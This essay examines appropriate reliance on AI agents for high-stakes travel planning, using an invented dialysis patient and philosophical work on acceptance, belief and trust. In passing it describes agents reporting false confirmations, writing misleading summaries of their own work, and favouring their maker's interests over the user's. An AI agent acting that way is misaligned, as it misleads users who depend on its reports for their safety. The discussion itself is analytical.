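# Appropriate Reliance on AI Agents for High-Stakes Planning

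## Handing a plan to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions, such as searching, booking or paying, toward a user's goal. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools, which are functions that let the model read an email, search an airline's fares or send a bank transfer. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents, describes how these parts work together. A control program, called the harness, gives the model the user's request and a record of every step so far. The model replies with the next tool to use, and the harness runs that tool and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model marks the task as complete.

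An AI agent's model chooses the actions, their order and their number as it works, rather than following steps written beforehand, and two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out. An agent's tools limit what it can do. How often it stops to ask the user depends on how its makers configured it, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026); the older voice assistants Siri and Alexa turn to the user at most steps. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent partly by its ability to act without a human approving each step.

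Delegation means having an agent make a plan, carry it out, or both. Programmers adopted it early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which users delegated a task to its coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August. Travel is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the owner of Booking.com launched Vayo, an agent that plans and manages trips (Bishop, 2026, *Booking Holdings unveils AI travel startup Vayo*). Vayo reads a traveler's email for existing reservations, fills gaps in the itinerary and makes bookings. In November it was still open only to invited users in the United States, and as of August AI tools accounted for less than 1% of all hotel nights booked (商傳媒, 2026, *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客*). Some suppliers refuse agents altogether. United Airlines has banned them from booking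 flights for customers (Stoltz, 2026, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*), so travelers may still have to book parts of a trip themselves.

### From instruction to finished bookings

A plan is an ordered set of steps, some of which depend on others, and it usually includes commitments to other people. In an invented example, a woman with kidney failure spends about four hours at a clinic three times a week while a dialysis machine cleans her blood. She wants to go abroad for three weeks, two in Lisbon and one in Porto, and asks an agent to plan and book the trip. The agent has to book flights, hotels, and about nine dialysis sessions at clinics that take visitors, get her insurer's approval for those sessions, and make all the payments.

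The steps depend on each other. The insurer wants to know the clinic and the dates before it approves anything, and the clinic wants her medical records before it confirms the dates. She has to take the train to Porto on a day without treatment. If the outbound flight moves by a day, the first session may have to move too, and the insurer's approval may no longer cover it. Each commitment makes later changes harder. A clinic that accepts her sets aside a machine and a nurse's time, and it may have no other opening that week.

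In one common approach, which researchers call plan-then-execute, the agent writes out the whole plan before acting on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a version built for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far behind today's, and acted in a simulation rather than with a real bank or airline. The same method is easy to apply to the dialysis trip.

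The user types an instruction, and the model drafts a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail. Step 4 might be "Book dialysis in Porto", with the dates and the name of the clinic underneath. The user can add, delete, rewrite or split steps. During execution, the agent turns each top-level step into exactly one action, a call to one tool with details such as the clinic, dates and patient filled in. If a step contains two actions, the agent may skip one, so "book the Porto clinic and send it the blood tests" could lead it to book the clinic without sending the tests. He et al. count such a step as a flaw in the plan and provide the split button to fix it.

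Before carrying out an action, the agent shows it to the user, who can approve it, type a comment and get a new proposal, or choose the action herself and fill in the details by hand. She then sees the result and either asks for another try or moves on. The task ends after the last step. Another try is free in a simulation, but with a real booking, the airline may not refund the first ticket.

He and colleagues argue that planning and execution should be kept separate so that users can see the agent's overall plan before it acts, and that step-by-step execution then gives them obvious places to step in. But this doesn't guarantee that they will. The same system can also run planning, execution or both automatically, and a user who automates both gets finished bookings without having edited a step or approved an action.

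Approval, meaning a user's agreement that a plan or action may go ahead, can also protect the user less than it appears to. In November 2026, Mastercard, the travel technology company Travelport and two partners demonstrated an agent that searched for a real flight, booked it, paid and had the ticket issued. The traveler first approved the exact booking and price, and the payment would have stopped if the transaction had not matched, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). This check protects the dialysis patient from an agent that buys a different flight, but it would still let the payment through if the flight she approved lands six hours after her first session starts.

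### Advice and delegation

Delegating travel planning to an AI agent differs from asking software for travel advice because a user who asks for advice still makes each choice. *How are AI agents used?* gives the example of investing, where a language model can describe several strategies, while an agent can also make the trades. If the patient asks a chatbot for dialysis clinics in Lisbon, she gets a list. She opens the clinics' websites, phones one of them, and learns that it has stopped taking visitors. She discovers that the list was wrong because she has to make every booking herself.

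If she delegates, she may never see most of the choices. The agent may have considered six clinics and dropped four. It may have mistaken an automatic reply, "we have received your request", for a confirmed place. None of this may appear in the final itinerary, which lists a clinic and a time for each treatment day whether or not the clinic expects her.

According to Mittal and colleagues, a user who hands a plan to an agent gives it discretion as well as authority. Instructions in ordinary language leave out most of how the work should be done, so the agent has to interpret the request, decide on the actions and choose how to report what it did. In one of He and colleagues' test tasks, for example, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and asks for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, returning tomorrow night. A human assistant would probably ask whether the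 dates were right. An agent could also ask, or it could book tomorrow's flights and report success.

The agent writes the report on its own work, which is probably the most awkward part of overseeing it. Someone supervising a builder can inspect the wall, but the patient's easiest evidence about the agent's work is the agent's own summary. If the agent misread the clinic's email, the summary will most likely repeat the mistake. To find the error, she has to read the email herself or ask the clinic.

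This problem predates AI agents. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) draws on theories of organizations, in which the person who delegates gives up direct control of the work in exchange for someone else's skill or knowledge, and usually knows less about the work than the one who does it. Mateescu also worries that, over time, people who stop taking part in an activity may lose the practical ability to supervise it. For example, a patient who has always had someone else arrange her dialysis abroad may not know which question to ask a clinic, unlike one who has arranged it herself five times.

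Delegation can still make sense. The patient delegates to avoid spending two weekends on clinic websites and insurance forms, and if she repeats every step of the agent's work, she will spend that time checking instead. Users can also delegate to different degrees. One who edits the plan and approves each booking keeps much of the control she would have with an adviser, while one who types a single sentence and waits for the tickets keeps very little. Most of the practical questions about agents concern users between these extremes, who check some things but not others.

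### Trust, reliance and their failures

Reliance is letting one's plans and actions depend on the agent performing as expected. Trust is an attitude toward the agent, which the user may report or an observer may infer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) states that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Trust tends to increase reliance, but a user can have one without the other. The patient may doubt the agent and rely on it anyway, because she flies on Friday and has no time to phone anyone. Or she may trust it completely and still phone the clinics, because her kidney specialist insists. In both cases, a questionnaire about trust would misrepresent how much she relies on the agent.

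Over-reliance is relying on an agent more than its reliability and the consequences of error justify, and under-reliance is relying on it less. He and colleagues follow a narrower usage that is common in research on human-AI teams, in which over-reliance means using an AI system's output when the system is wrong or does worse than the person would. That usage is convenient in an experiment, where the researcher knows the right answer, but it leaves out the consequences of an error. When the definition includes them, the same agent with the same error rate can deserve reliance for the hotel in Porto but not for the clinic. A good outcome also doesn't show that the user relied on the agent appropriately. If the patient checks nothing, she may have over-relied even if every session happens to be in order.

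The vocabulary of reliance predates AI agents and comes from research on automation in cockpits, on ships and in industrial plants. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation and leads people to monitor it badly, from disuse, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to alarms that go off falsely so often that operators ignore them. They used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without considering how it affects the people left to monitor the machine. Lee and See (2004) took up the same distinctions and examined calibration, or how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Their review opens with examples of misuse and disuse. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus. The crew of the cruise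 ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship was off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Much of that work carries over to agents, with the large difference that an agent's functions are not fixed. Mittal and colleagues note that earlier automated systems worked within fixed sets of actions and predefined workflows, while agents take loosely worded requests over a far wider range of tasks. A pilot can therefore train on everything an autopilot does. The patient cannot learn in advance how her agent behaves when a Portuguese clinic replies with a question about her hepatitis status, and the agent may never have dealt with such a question before.

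### What makes a planning task high-stakes

The size of the possible loss is the most obvious part of it. On the dialysis trip, a poor hotel is a nuisance, but a missed session is dangerous because fluid and potassium build up in the blood between treatments, and enough potassium can stop the heart.

Whether anyone can undo the error matters nearly as much. If a hotel offers free cancellation, the patient can cancel the booking until the day before. Money sent to the wrong account may not be recoverable, and damage to her health may be permanent.

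It also matters when an error comes to light. If the patient learns on the day of booking that the clinic never confirmed, she can write to another clinic. If she learns it at the clinic's front desk on a Saturday evening, two days after her last treatment, she may end up in an emergency room. The *Royal Majesty* was off course for hours, during which a look at another instrument could have saved the ship. Agents are prone to errors that come to light late. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026), an article on another AI travel agent, lists inaccurate confirmations among the known limits of such systems, and a false confirmation removes the signal that would have led the user to check. Mittal and colleagues questioned experienced users, who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice.

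Finally, some errors harm people who never chose to use the agent. If the agent reserves places at two Lisbon clinics to be safe and keeps both, another patient may not get a place.

Stakes depend more on the person and the step than on the type of task. He and colleagues asked a small pilot group how risky it would be to rely on an assistant for various errands. Flight booking and trip planning ranked in the less risky half, and a television repair appointment in the riskier half. That judgment of flights and trips is reasonable for most travelers but would be a bad guide for the dialysis patient, even though most steps in her plan are low-stakes too. A long record of good hotel bookings is weak evidence of how well the agent deals with clinics.

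Dependencies complicate this further, because a minor error in one step can have serious consequences for a later one. If the first treatment session is at seven in the morning, booking an evening flight that often runs late the night before puts the treatment at risk. A user who checks only the steps that look dangerous will miss this, because the choice of flight looks like a matter of comfort.

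The trip raises three questions that apply whenever someone hands an agent a plan in which errors could do serious harm. What do users take for granted about the agent's reliability? What should they take for granted, given that a missed error can do far more harm than a needless check? Where the two differ, how can anyone detect the gap and narrow it?

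## Believing an agent is reliable and taking it for granted

A user can believe an agent is reliable without taking its reliability for granted, and the reverse is also possible. Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean taking a claim as given when deliberating in a particular context, whether or not one fully believes it. Acceptance in this sense doesn't mean approving a plan. A user's reliability premise is the claim that the agent will do a task well enough, when she takes that claim as given and reasons from it. The dialysis patient uses such a premise if she thinks, "The agent has dealt with the Lisbon clinic, so I can pay for the flights."

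### Acceptance

Much of the discussion goes back to Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he argued that people decide what to do by reasoning from both their beliefs and the claims they accept in a given context. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is also relevant.

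Bratman's main example, which Paglieri quotes in full in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, is a building project. Bratman has to decide whether to do all the work at once or split it in two, and he isn't sure he can afford all of it. The carpenter, the plumber and the other contractors can give him only a range of prices. So he takes for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and works out on that basis whether he has the money. If someone offered him a bet on the final cost, he would not take this for granted, though his beliefs about the prices would be the same.

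Belief doesn't shift with context in this way. Soter remarks in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that it would be very strange to believe on Tuesdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun and not believe it on Thursdays. Beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence, so nobody can adopt one just because it would be useful. People have much more control over what they accept. A lawyer who thinks her client is guilty can accept that he is innocent while in the courtroom and stop accepting it at brunch with her friends.

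In the building project, one error would be worse than the other, and this difference is one of five kinds of practical pressure that Bratman described. Another is the need to simplify one's reasoning. A third is cooperation. If the dialysis patient travels with her sister, they have to plan around the same assumptions. The fourth is a special tie to another person. Someone whose close friend is accused of a crime may take the friend's innocence for granted when deciding whether to invite him to dinner, but not when sitting on a jury. The fifth is that some planning can't start without an assumption. A soldier writes home in the morning that he may not live through the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to make it.

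Bratman also distinguished accepting something from merely supposing or pretending it. The patient supposes when she asks herself what she would do if the Porto clinic turned her away, then goes back to her plans. She pretends when she assures the friend who recommended the agent that it did a fine job, while quietly phoning every clinic. If she accepts that it did a fine job, she relies on that when she spends money.

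What the patient accepts early on affects most of what she decides later. Bratman (1999) starts from the fact that people with limited time make partial plans and fill them in as they go. The parts they have settled raise new problems and rule out some solutions. Once the patient accepts that the Lisbon sessions are in order, she looks for flights, trains and hotels that fit them and ignores the rest. If the sessions are not in order, all of those bookings depend on a false premise.

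The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in 1989. In the definition Soter quotes, to accept that p is to make it one's policy to use p as a premise, either everywhere or only in certain contexts. Belief, for Cohen, is a disposition to feel that something is true, and it comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) add that the policy extends to whatever the person concedes follows from p. A patient who accepts that the agent has arranged her treatment properly, and who grants that this includes giving the insurer the right dates, has to treat the dates as right too. She may still feel uneasy about the insurer, even if she is confident about the agent in general. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen applies the distinction to juries and asks whether a verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they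 accept.

Cohen and Bratman disagree about whether people who reason from something they believe also accept it. Cohen counts any premise in practical reasoning as accepted, whether or not the person believes it. Bratman, as Soter reads him, treats belief as the background that guides us by default and acceptance as a way of adjusting that background. In Cohen's sense, a confident user who plans on the agent's success both believes and accepts that the agent will succeed. Cohen's broader definition is more useful for studying users, because an observer can often see that someone has taken the agent's work as given long before it is clear what she believes.

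Paglieri doubts that acceptance is a separate attitude. The man with the building project believes that top prices are unlikely but possible, and that they would put him in serious financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. Those beliefs and that goal explain his caution, and Paglieri explains the friend and the soldier the same way. This seems right about the building project, and probably about many users who hedge. It is less convincing for a user who doubts the agent but plans as though nothing could be wrong. Her beliefs and goals may well explain why she started planning that way, but her doubt no longer affects her decisions, and it is useful to have a word for that.

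### Planning on something that has yet to happen

Much of what the patient plans around hasn't happened yet, including some of the agent's own actions. *Planning on a Prior Intention* (Alonso, 2020) examines how people plan around their own intentions. Someone who intends to spend the weekend in Chicago can plan to see a basketball game on Saturday and have lunch with an old friend on Sunday, on the premise that he will be there. The friend can plan on the same premise. According to the philosopher J. David Velleman, this works only if intending to go involves believing that one will, because no one would have reason to plan on his being in Chicago if he were agnostic about it himself.

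Alonso agrees that planning on a premise requires some cognitive attitude toward it, and that wanting or being determined to go isn't enough. But he thinks the attitude is reliance rather than belief. In *What is reliance?* (Alonso, 2014), he gives reliance its own aim, which is to guide thought and action sensibly given the person's ends, so people usually adopt and revise it for practical reasons. Lee and See called reliance a behavior, but Alonso means the attitude behind the behavior, which a person can have before she acts.

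The idea extends easily to an agent's performance, except that the planner has less control over whether the premise is true. Someone who plans on being in Chicago can help make it true by getting on the train, but the patient's determination has no effect on whether the agent's booking is sound. She can only check the booking or take over the job herself, so sensible reliance on an agent needs more outside support.

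*Knowledge and acceptance* (Heil, 2023) proposes that a person may accept a claim for some purpose only if she knows that relying on it serves that purpose best. In one example, a scientist has to work out quickly how much fuel a lunar module needs. She uses Newton's laws, which she believes to be false, because she knows they are accurate enough for the job and much faster to use. In another, an engineer designing a particle collider uses the same laws because he hates difficult calculations, but they aren't precise enough for a collider. A patient who assumes the agent got everything right because phoning Portugal is tedious resembles the engineer, unless she has some idea how well the agent reads clinics' emails. Heil's standard may be too demanding, since users of new agents rarely know much of this kind, but it rightly requires that an assumption made for convenience also be good enough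 for its purpose.

### No longer asking

The man with the building project knows that he is assuming something, but people often depend on things without noticing that they are assuming anything. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust in which a person relies on something without questioning its reliability. An experienced climber who trusts her rope concentrates on the climb without thinking about the rope. A novice may depend on the rope just as much, but she keeps worrying about it, so she doesn't yet trust it in this way. Nguyen trusts an online calendar as the experienced climber trusts her rope, and simply turns up at whatever events it shows.

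To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to take it immediately that the thing will do its job with a disposition to deflect questions about doing so. A strong enough reason can still make a person question the thing, but they never consider many things that would ordinarily count against believing it is reliable. Trust is also compatible with general doubts, as when a memory researcher studies the failings of human memory but still goes to the doctor at the hour she remembers.

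People come to this attitude in different ways. A climber may decide to stop questioning a rope because it has held her many times. A toddler eats whatever his father hands him without ever having questioned it. Adults can also trust without having decided to. After another car hit Nguyen's head-on, he realized that he had been trusting other drivers all along. His opinion of the average driver was no lower, and he depended on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer do so without worrying.

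Someone who merely decides to assume something leaves the question open. Bratman could say what he is assuming about the plumber and why, and the offer of a bet is enough to make him reconsider. The experienced climber, however, might leave the rope off a list of her assumptions. An assumption ought to lapse when it stops being useful, whereas trust of Nguyen's kind lasts until something disrupts it. An assumption can also turn into this kind of trust. A patient might decide in a busy month to assume that the agent can arrange hotels, and by her fourth trip have forgotten that she made that decision.

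Nguyen defends the unquestioning attitude as a reasonable strategy for people who can't examine everything, and it surely is reasonable for calendars. With an agent, the disposition to deflect questions is risky, because small oddities may be the only warning a user gets that something has gone wrong. For example, a clinic's email might thank a patient for her enquiry but mention no date.

### Four travelers

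Suppose four dialysis patients give the same agent the same instructions for three weeks in Portugal.

| Traveler | What happens | Believes the agent is reliable? | Uses a reliability premise? | Has stopped asking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Phones every clinic anyway | Yes | Not for the clinics | No |
| Owen | Doubts the agent, but pays and packs | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Never wonders about it | In part | Not by choice | Yes |
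| Dev | Checks the clinics and leaves the hotels alone | Not sure | For the hotels only | No |

Ruth has taken four trips with the agent and would bet that it has made no mistakes. She still phones the clinics, because a missed error could harm her far more than a needless call would, and until they answer she plans as though one of them might not be expecting her. So she believes the agent is right without accepting that it is. In Alonso's terms, she relies on the clinics' word for her treatment, not on the agent's. By Nguyen's definition, she doesn't trust the agent with the clinics at all, however highly she thinks of it, because trust depends on what a person leaves unexamined. She is the reverse of the memory researcher, who doubts memory in general but still acts on each memory.

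Owen thinks there is about a one in four chance that the agent has botched at least one session. His flight leaves on Friday, and he pays for a non-refundable wine tour between two treatments. He resembles Bratman's soldier, except that the soldier can't find out whether he'll survive the day, while Owen could try to check his sessions by phone. The soldier's excuse applies to Owen only if he really can't check. If he packs his medical records and a list of Lisbon hospitals that could treat him, he is planning around the risk, and Paglieri's description fits him: he believes that things may go wrong, and he wants to go anyway. If he makes no such preparations, he has accepted as a premise that the agent handled every session correctly, even though he doesn't believe it.

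Carla typed one sentence, received an itinerary and started packing. She chose no policy, so it would be a stretch to say that she accepts anything in Bratman's or Cohen's sense. Whether she believes the agent is reliable depends on what belief is. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats believing something, like being hot-tempered, as fitting a certain profile of dispositions. According to a later post, *Is it Psychologically Possible for the Skeptic to Suspend All Belief*, the profile includes saying that the thing is true, building plans on it, and feeling surprise if it turns out false. Carla builds plans on the agent's success and would be astonished to find no machine waiting for her. Yet if someone asked her whether such a program can tell an automatic reply from a real confirmation, she might well say no. She fits part of the profile, and Nguyen's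 account describes her better than the others do.

Dev comes closest to what Bratman had in mind, and he has the trickiest job. Suppose the Porto clinic sends a car for its patients at six in the morning and asks for his address. When Dev was choosing restaurants, he could take it as given that the agent had booked the hotel on the itinerary. Now his treatment depends on that booking, so he ought to check it before giving the clinic his address. Assuming the agent's reliability "for the hotels only" works as long as he notices when a hotel detail affects his dialysis.

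### Whether anyone can trust an AI agent

Nguyen writes of trusting ropes, but most philosophers of trust follow Annette Baier and use the word only for relations between people. On this view, we can rely on objects and be disappointed by them, but only someone we trust can betray us.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this to AI. He was responding to a European Commission expert group, which had held that people should be able to trust AI systems themselves as well as the organizations behind them. Ryan argues that when we trust a person, we are confident that she will do something, think her competent to do it, and make ourselves vulnerable to her. All of this can also be true when we deal with AI. But we also expect a person we trust to act out of goodwill or because she ought to, and we may feel betrayed if she doesn't. An AI system has no goodwill and can't answer for what it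 does, so in Ryan's view we can only rely on it. He thinks calling this trust is harmful because it draws attention away from the people responsible, who are those who develop and use the system. Ryan had narrower systems than today's agents in mind, but his argument is about motives and responsibility, so a wider range of tasks doesn't by itself weaken it.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree, and add that users don't need moral trust. Users need the system to be reliable, meaning consistently competent in the cases that arise and in similar ones that might have arisen, and they need some way of knowing how reliable it is. Dorsch and Deroy recommend showing users a reliability score. Their main example is a tool that scores calls about suspected child mistreatment, and they limit the proposal to machine-learning systems trained on data with known right answers.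 That is a serious limitation for travel agents, because nobody has a data set of dialysis holidays labelled as right or wrong. A score for an agent's bookings in general would also give the patient little information about a clinic in Porto.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, defend describing users' relationships with AI assistants in terms of trust. They point out that many people who know they are dealing with a machine still experience the relationship as one of trust, and that AI systems often lack the predictability that reliance is supposed to rest on. For such trust to be justified, they argue, users need grounds to expect both the assistant and its developer to be competent and aligned with users' interests. They work at Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants, but their argument is not especially favorable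 to developers.

I think alignment matters most for the patient, because an agent can be highly competent and still choose hotels that suit the company that made it.

Vayo, for example, comes from the owner of Booking.com, which earns money when travelers book rooms on the site. Someone who prefers to speak only of reliance can make the same point by asking what the agent reliably does and for whom.

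The dispute also affects whom she holds to account. If a session falls through, Ryan would have her direct the complaint at the company, and Manzini and colleagues would largely agree, since they count the developer among the things she trusts. Reserving the word "trust" for people also has a drawback, because a user then can't properly distrust an agent either, and she may badly need a way to say that she does. The dispute doesn't affect whether she should phone the clinic, since neither side thinks that a warm feeling toward the agent is evidence that the clinic expects her.

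### Telling the states apart

A log of what users do won't distinguish these states, because Owen, Carla and a confident user who sees no need to check would all open the itinerary, edit nothing and call nobody. More generally, Soter says that a person who fully succeeds in accepting a claim could reason and act just like one who believes it. But the accounts' definitions do imply some differences that an observer could look for, and only experiments can show how well those differences identify the states in real users.

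One test is a bet in which a researcher asks each person how likely it is that all nine sessions are in order, and pays for accuracy. Owen's odds should differ from what his plans imply, while the confident user's odds should match the plans that user makes. Ruth's odds should be higher than her phone calls suggest.

New information should also affect them differently. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, contrast belief, which responds to evidence, with an assumption, which a person keeps as long as it is useful. A report that the agent often mistakes automatic replies for confirmations should therefore lower the confident user's estimate a lot and Owen's less, because he already suspected this. If someone then offers to phone the clinics for free, Owen loses his practical reason for assuming that all is well, and he should accept. The offer is a weaker test than the report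 of whether someone believes or only assumes, because a cautious believer like Ruth would accept too.

Distraction may also help. On Soter's account, accepting something against one's own belief takes effort, because the person has to keep catching the belief before it influences her. When she is busy or tired, she is liable to slip back into it. So under pressure Owen might find himself looking up hospitals in Lisbon. Neither the confident user nor Carla has a doubt to hold back.

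Surprise doesn't distinguish Carla from the confident user, because both will be shocked if the Porto clinic has never heard of them. Only Owen will have half expected it. To tell Carla and the confident user apart, a researcher has to ask why they didn't check. The confident user should cite evidence, such as four trips without a mistake. Owen should cite his Friday flight, and Dev should say that he was assuming reliability only for the hotels. Carla will probably have to think. Because people invent reasons after the fact, her hesitation may be more informative than her answer. The question has to come last, because once a researcher asks Carla whether the agent is reliable, she will have considered it for the first time.

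## Whether high stakes change what one may believe or only what one may assume

Ruth believes the agent planned her dialysis correctly but still phones the clinics to check. Most people would call this sensible. Philosophers disagree about why, particularly about whether the danger of missing a session changes only what she may assume or also what she knows or believes.

### The argument from unequal error costs

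The case for Ruth's caution runs as follows:

1. If Ruth takes for granted that the agent arranged her dialysis properly and it didn't, she could end up in the hospital. If she doubts it needlessly, she loses an hour on the phone.
2. What a person takes as given when deciding what to do may depend on the costs of error as well as on the evidence.
3. The cost of an error is not evidence that the error has happened.
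4. So Ruth may refuse to take the agent's reliability as given, or even plan as if it had made an error, while believing that it probably hasn't.

The first premise describes Ruth's situation and may not be true of someone else's. The third premise is hard to deny, because a missed session would be just as dangerous if the agent never made mistakes. Most of the dispute is about the second premise and what "believing" means in the conclusion.

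Bratman's example of a building project, in which he assumes that every contractor will charge the top price, supports the second premise. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, explains that if Bratman guesses too low, he may spend all his money on an unfinished building and go bankrupt, while guessing too high carries no comparable loss. Bratman's other example is a driver on a narrow, winding road who assumes at every blind turn that a car is coming, even though she thinks it unlikely.

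The builder and the driver assume the worse possibility, which goes further than leaving the question open. This is easy for the driver, who only has to slow down. If Ruth assumed that no clinic was expecting her, she would have to find nine more sessions elsewhere, whereas leaving the question open requires only some phone calls. So the argument usually gives her reason to refuse the reliability premise, but to assume the opposite only when doing so adds little burden.

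### Costs as reasons to believe

On Bratman's position, the stakes change what Ruth accepts, while her belief still follows the evidence. Lynch defends this by imagining that Ruth treats the costs as reasons for belief. She would have to think, "The evidence that the clinic has booked me is very strong, but it would be disastrous to be wrong, so it hasn't booked me." Nobody could sincerely reason that way, though it would be ordinary to conclude from the same thoughts, "So I'll ask before I fly." The disaster would come from acting on the belief, so she can avoid it while keeping the belief, as long as she doesn't act on it.

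Lynch criticizes a psychological theory that people demand more evidence before believing something when a false belief would have worse consequences for them. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, the CIA suspects an officer named Gordon of being a double agent. Gordon's colleagues and parents have about the same evidence, but his colleagues would be in danger if they wrongly thought him innocent, so they lean toward thinking him guilty. Lynch replies that the colleagues may only be treating him as guilty while believing that he is probably innocent.

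Ema Sullivan-Bissett suggests a more careful version of the theory, in which the stakes set how much evidence a person needs but are not themselves reasons for the belief. Lynch compares this to a teacher who sets a pass mark for practical reasons and then grades the essays purely on their quality. But the teacher could grade the essays first and choose the pass mark afterward. The practical reasons would then clearly be among the reasons a student failed, and Lynch thinks the same holds for belief.

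Fear might also raise a person's standard of evidence without any reasoning. Lynch admits to having no argument that rules this out, and it seems likely enough that a frightened patient would stop believing her itinerary. But this psychological change wouldn't show that the danger had made her belief less reasonable.

### Whether Ruth still knows

A more serious objection to Bratman's position is that if Ruth knows the clinic expects her, it is odd that she can't reason from this knowledge when the stakes are high. Some philosophers conclude that she doesn't know it, because a person can lose knowledge when the stakes rise, even if her evidence hasn't changed. They call this pragmatic encroachment.

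Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe three sandwiches in a fridge. Hannah, who made them, has told Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right. In a second version, Sarah is serving her nephew, who would die if he ate peanut butter. She can't tell the two nut butters apart by looking, so she gives him the tuna. Her evidence is the same both times, yet people are inclined to say that she knows which sandwich is almond butter when she serves the friend but not when she serves the nephew. The difference would be explained by a general principle that people don't know a claim is true if it would be irrational for them to act as if it were.

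Ross and Schroeder grant the principle for the sake of argument and ask what kind of belief would make it true. Dorit Ganson and others have defended the view that believing something is just being confident enough to act as if it were true in the situations that matter. On this view, a person can stop believing something when the stakes rise, even if their confidence stays the same. Ross and Schroeder find this implausible. Suppose someone offers Stella a bet in which she wins a penny if steel is stronger than Styrofoam and dies if it isn't. She should refuse, but she surely still believes that steel is stronger.

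Ross and Schroeder hold that believing something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in one's reasoning, which an obvious danger can override. Ruth would keep her belief about the clinic but set it aside while she decides whether to phone, since dropping the belief and then forming it again would be wasted effort. She would lose the knowledge, however, because knowing requires that she could rationally reason from the belief at that moment. Their position is closer to Bratman's than it looks, since Ruth goes on believing in both cases. But if her sister asks, "Do you know they're expecting you?", on Bratman's view she can say, "Yes, but I'm checking," while on Ross and Schroeder's she should say no.

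The best argument for encroachment may not involve high stakes. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, describes a game in which Anisa picks one of two sentences and says whether it is true, winning $50 if she is right. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four." The blue one dates the Battle of Agincourt to 1415, which she read last night in a reliable book. She picks blue and wins, but her choice was irrational because she took a small risk and got nothing in return. Yet if she still knew the date, she knew that blue would win, and it is hard to see what was wrong with choosing it. Weatherson concludes that she lost the knowledge when she entered the game, and attributes the loss to long odds, where a person risks much more than she stands to gain, rather than to high stakes. The same reasoning applies to a hotel booking that the patient can confirm with one tap. Taking the booking for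 granted may be unreasonable simply because it is so easy to check.

Many philosophers find it absurd that offering someone a bet could destroy their knowledge and withdrawing the offer could restore it. Weatherson accepts that this is counterintuitive but replies that every view of Anisa's case is counterintuitive. The alternatives are that she never knew the date, that her choice was fine, or that it can be irrational to do what one knows will turn out best. *Belief* (2024), a chapter of the same book, extends the argument to belief. A big part of believing something is being willing to start an inquiry from it, and Ruth can hardly start from the premise that the agent made no mistake when she is phoning to find out whether it did.

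Anderson and Hawthorne (2019) argue in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes* that the two ideas behind encroachment, that small gaps in a person's evidence can affect what she ought to do and that higher stakes make knowledge harder to have, fit together badly. The intuitions may also be fragile. In a well-known story like Sarah's, a woman has to decide whether to rely on a bank being open on Saturday. Roeber reports that changing only what she says about her own knowledge, and not her stakes, can lead people to judge that she does know. These difficulties make Bratman's position the safer basis for advice to travelers. It gives Ruth a reason to phone without first settling what she knows.

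### Doing without acceptance

A Bayesian can take Paglieri's doubt about acceptance further. Bayesians represent a person's state of mind by probabilities and her goals by utilities. They can argue that the two together explain Ruth's phone calls, and that acceptance is only a shortcut for people who can't do all the calculations.

The shortcut is hard to avoid, however. Ross and Schroeder describe Renzo, who has to return a DVD before the shop closes. One train costs $3 and certainly gets him there on time. The other costs $2 but has an even chance of not stopping, in which case he pays a $5 fine, so it costs him $4.50 on average. He takes the $3 train, ignoring the chance that the ticket scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another. If he puts that chance at one in 10,000, he must consider four possibilities instead of two, and the average costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002, which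 leaves his decision the same. The patient has nine dialysis sessions, each either in order or not, so she has 512 combinations to consider before she gets to the flights. Even Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, held that people must treat some uncertain consequences as sure.

The Bayesian can agree and add that ignoring a possibility is safe only if considering it wouldn't change the decision. Renzo can ignore the scanner because a rejected ticket costs him $3 at most, but he couldn't if a rejection meant a night in jail.

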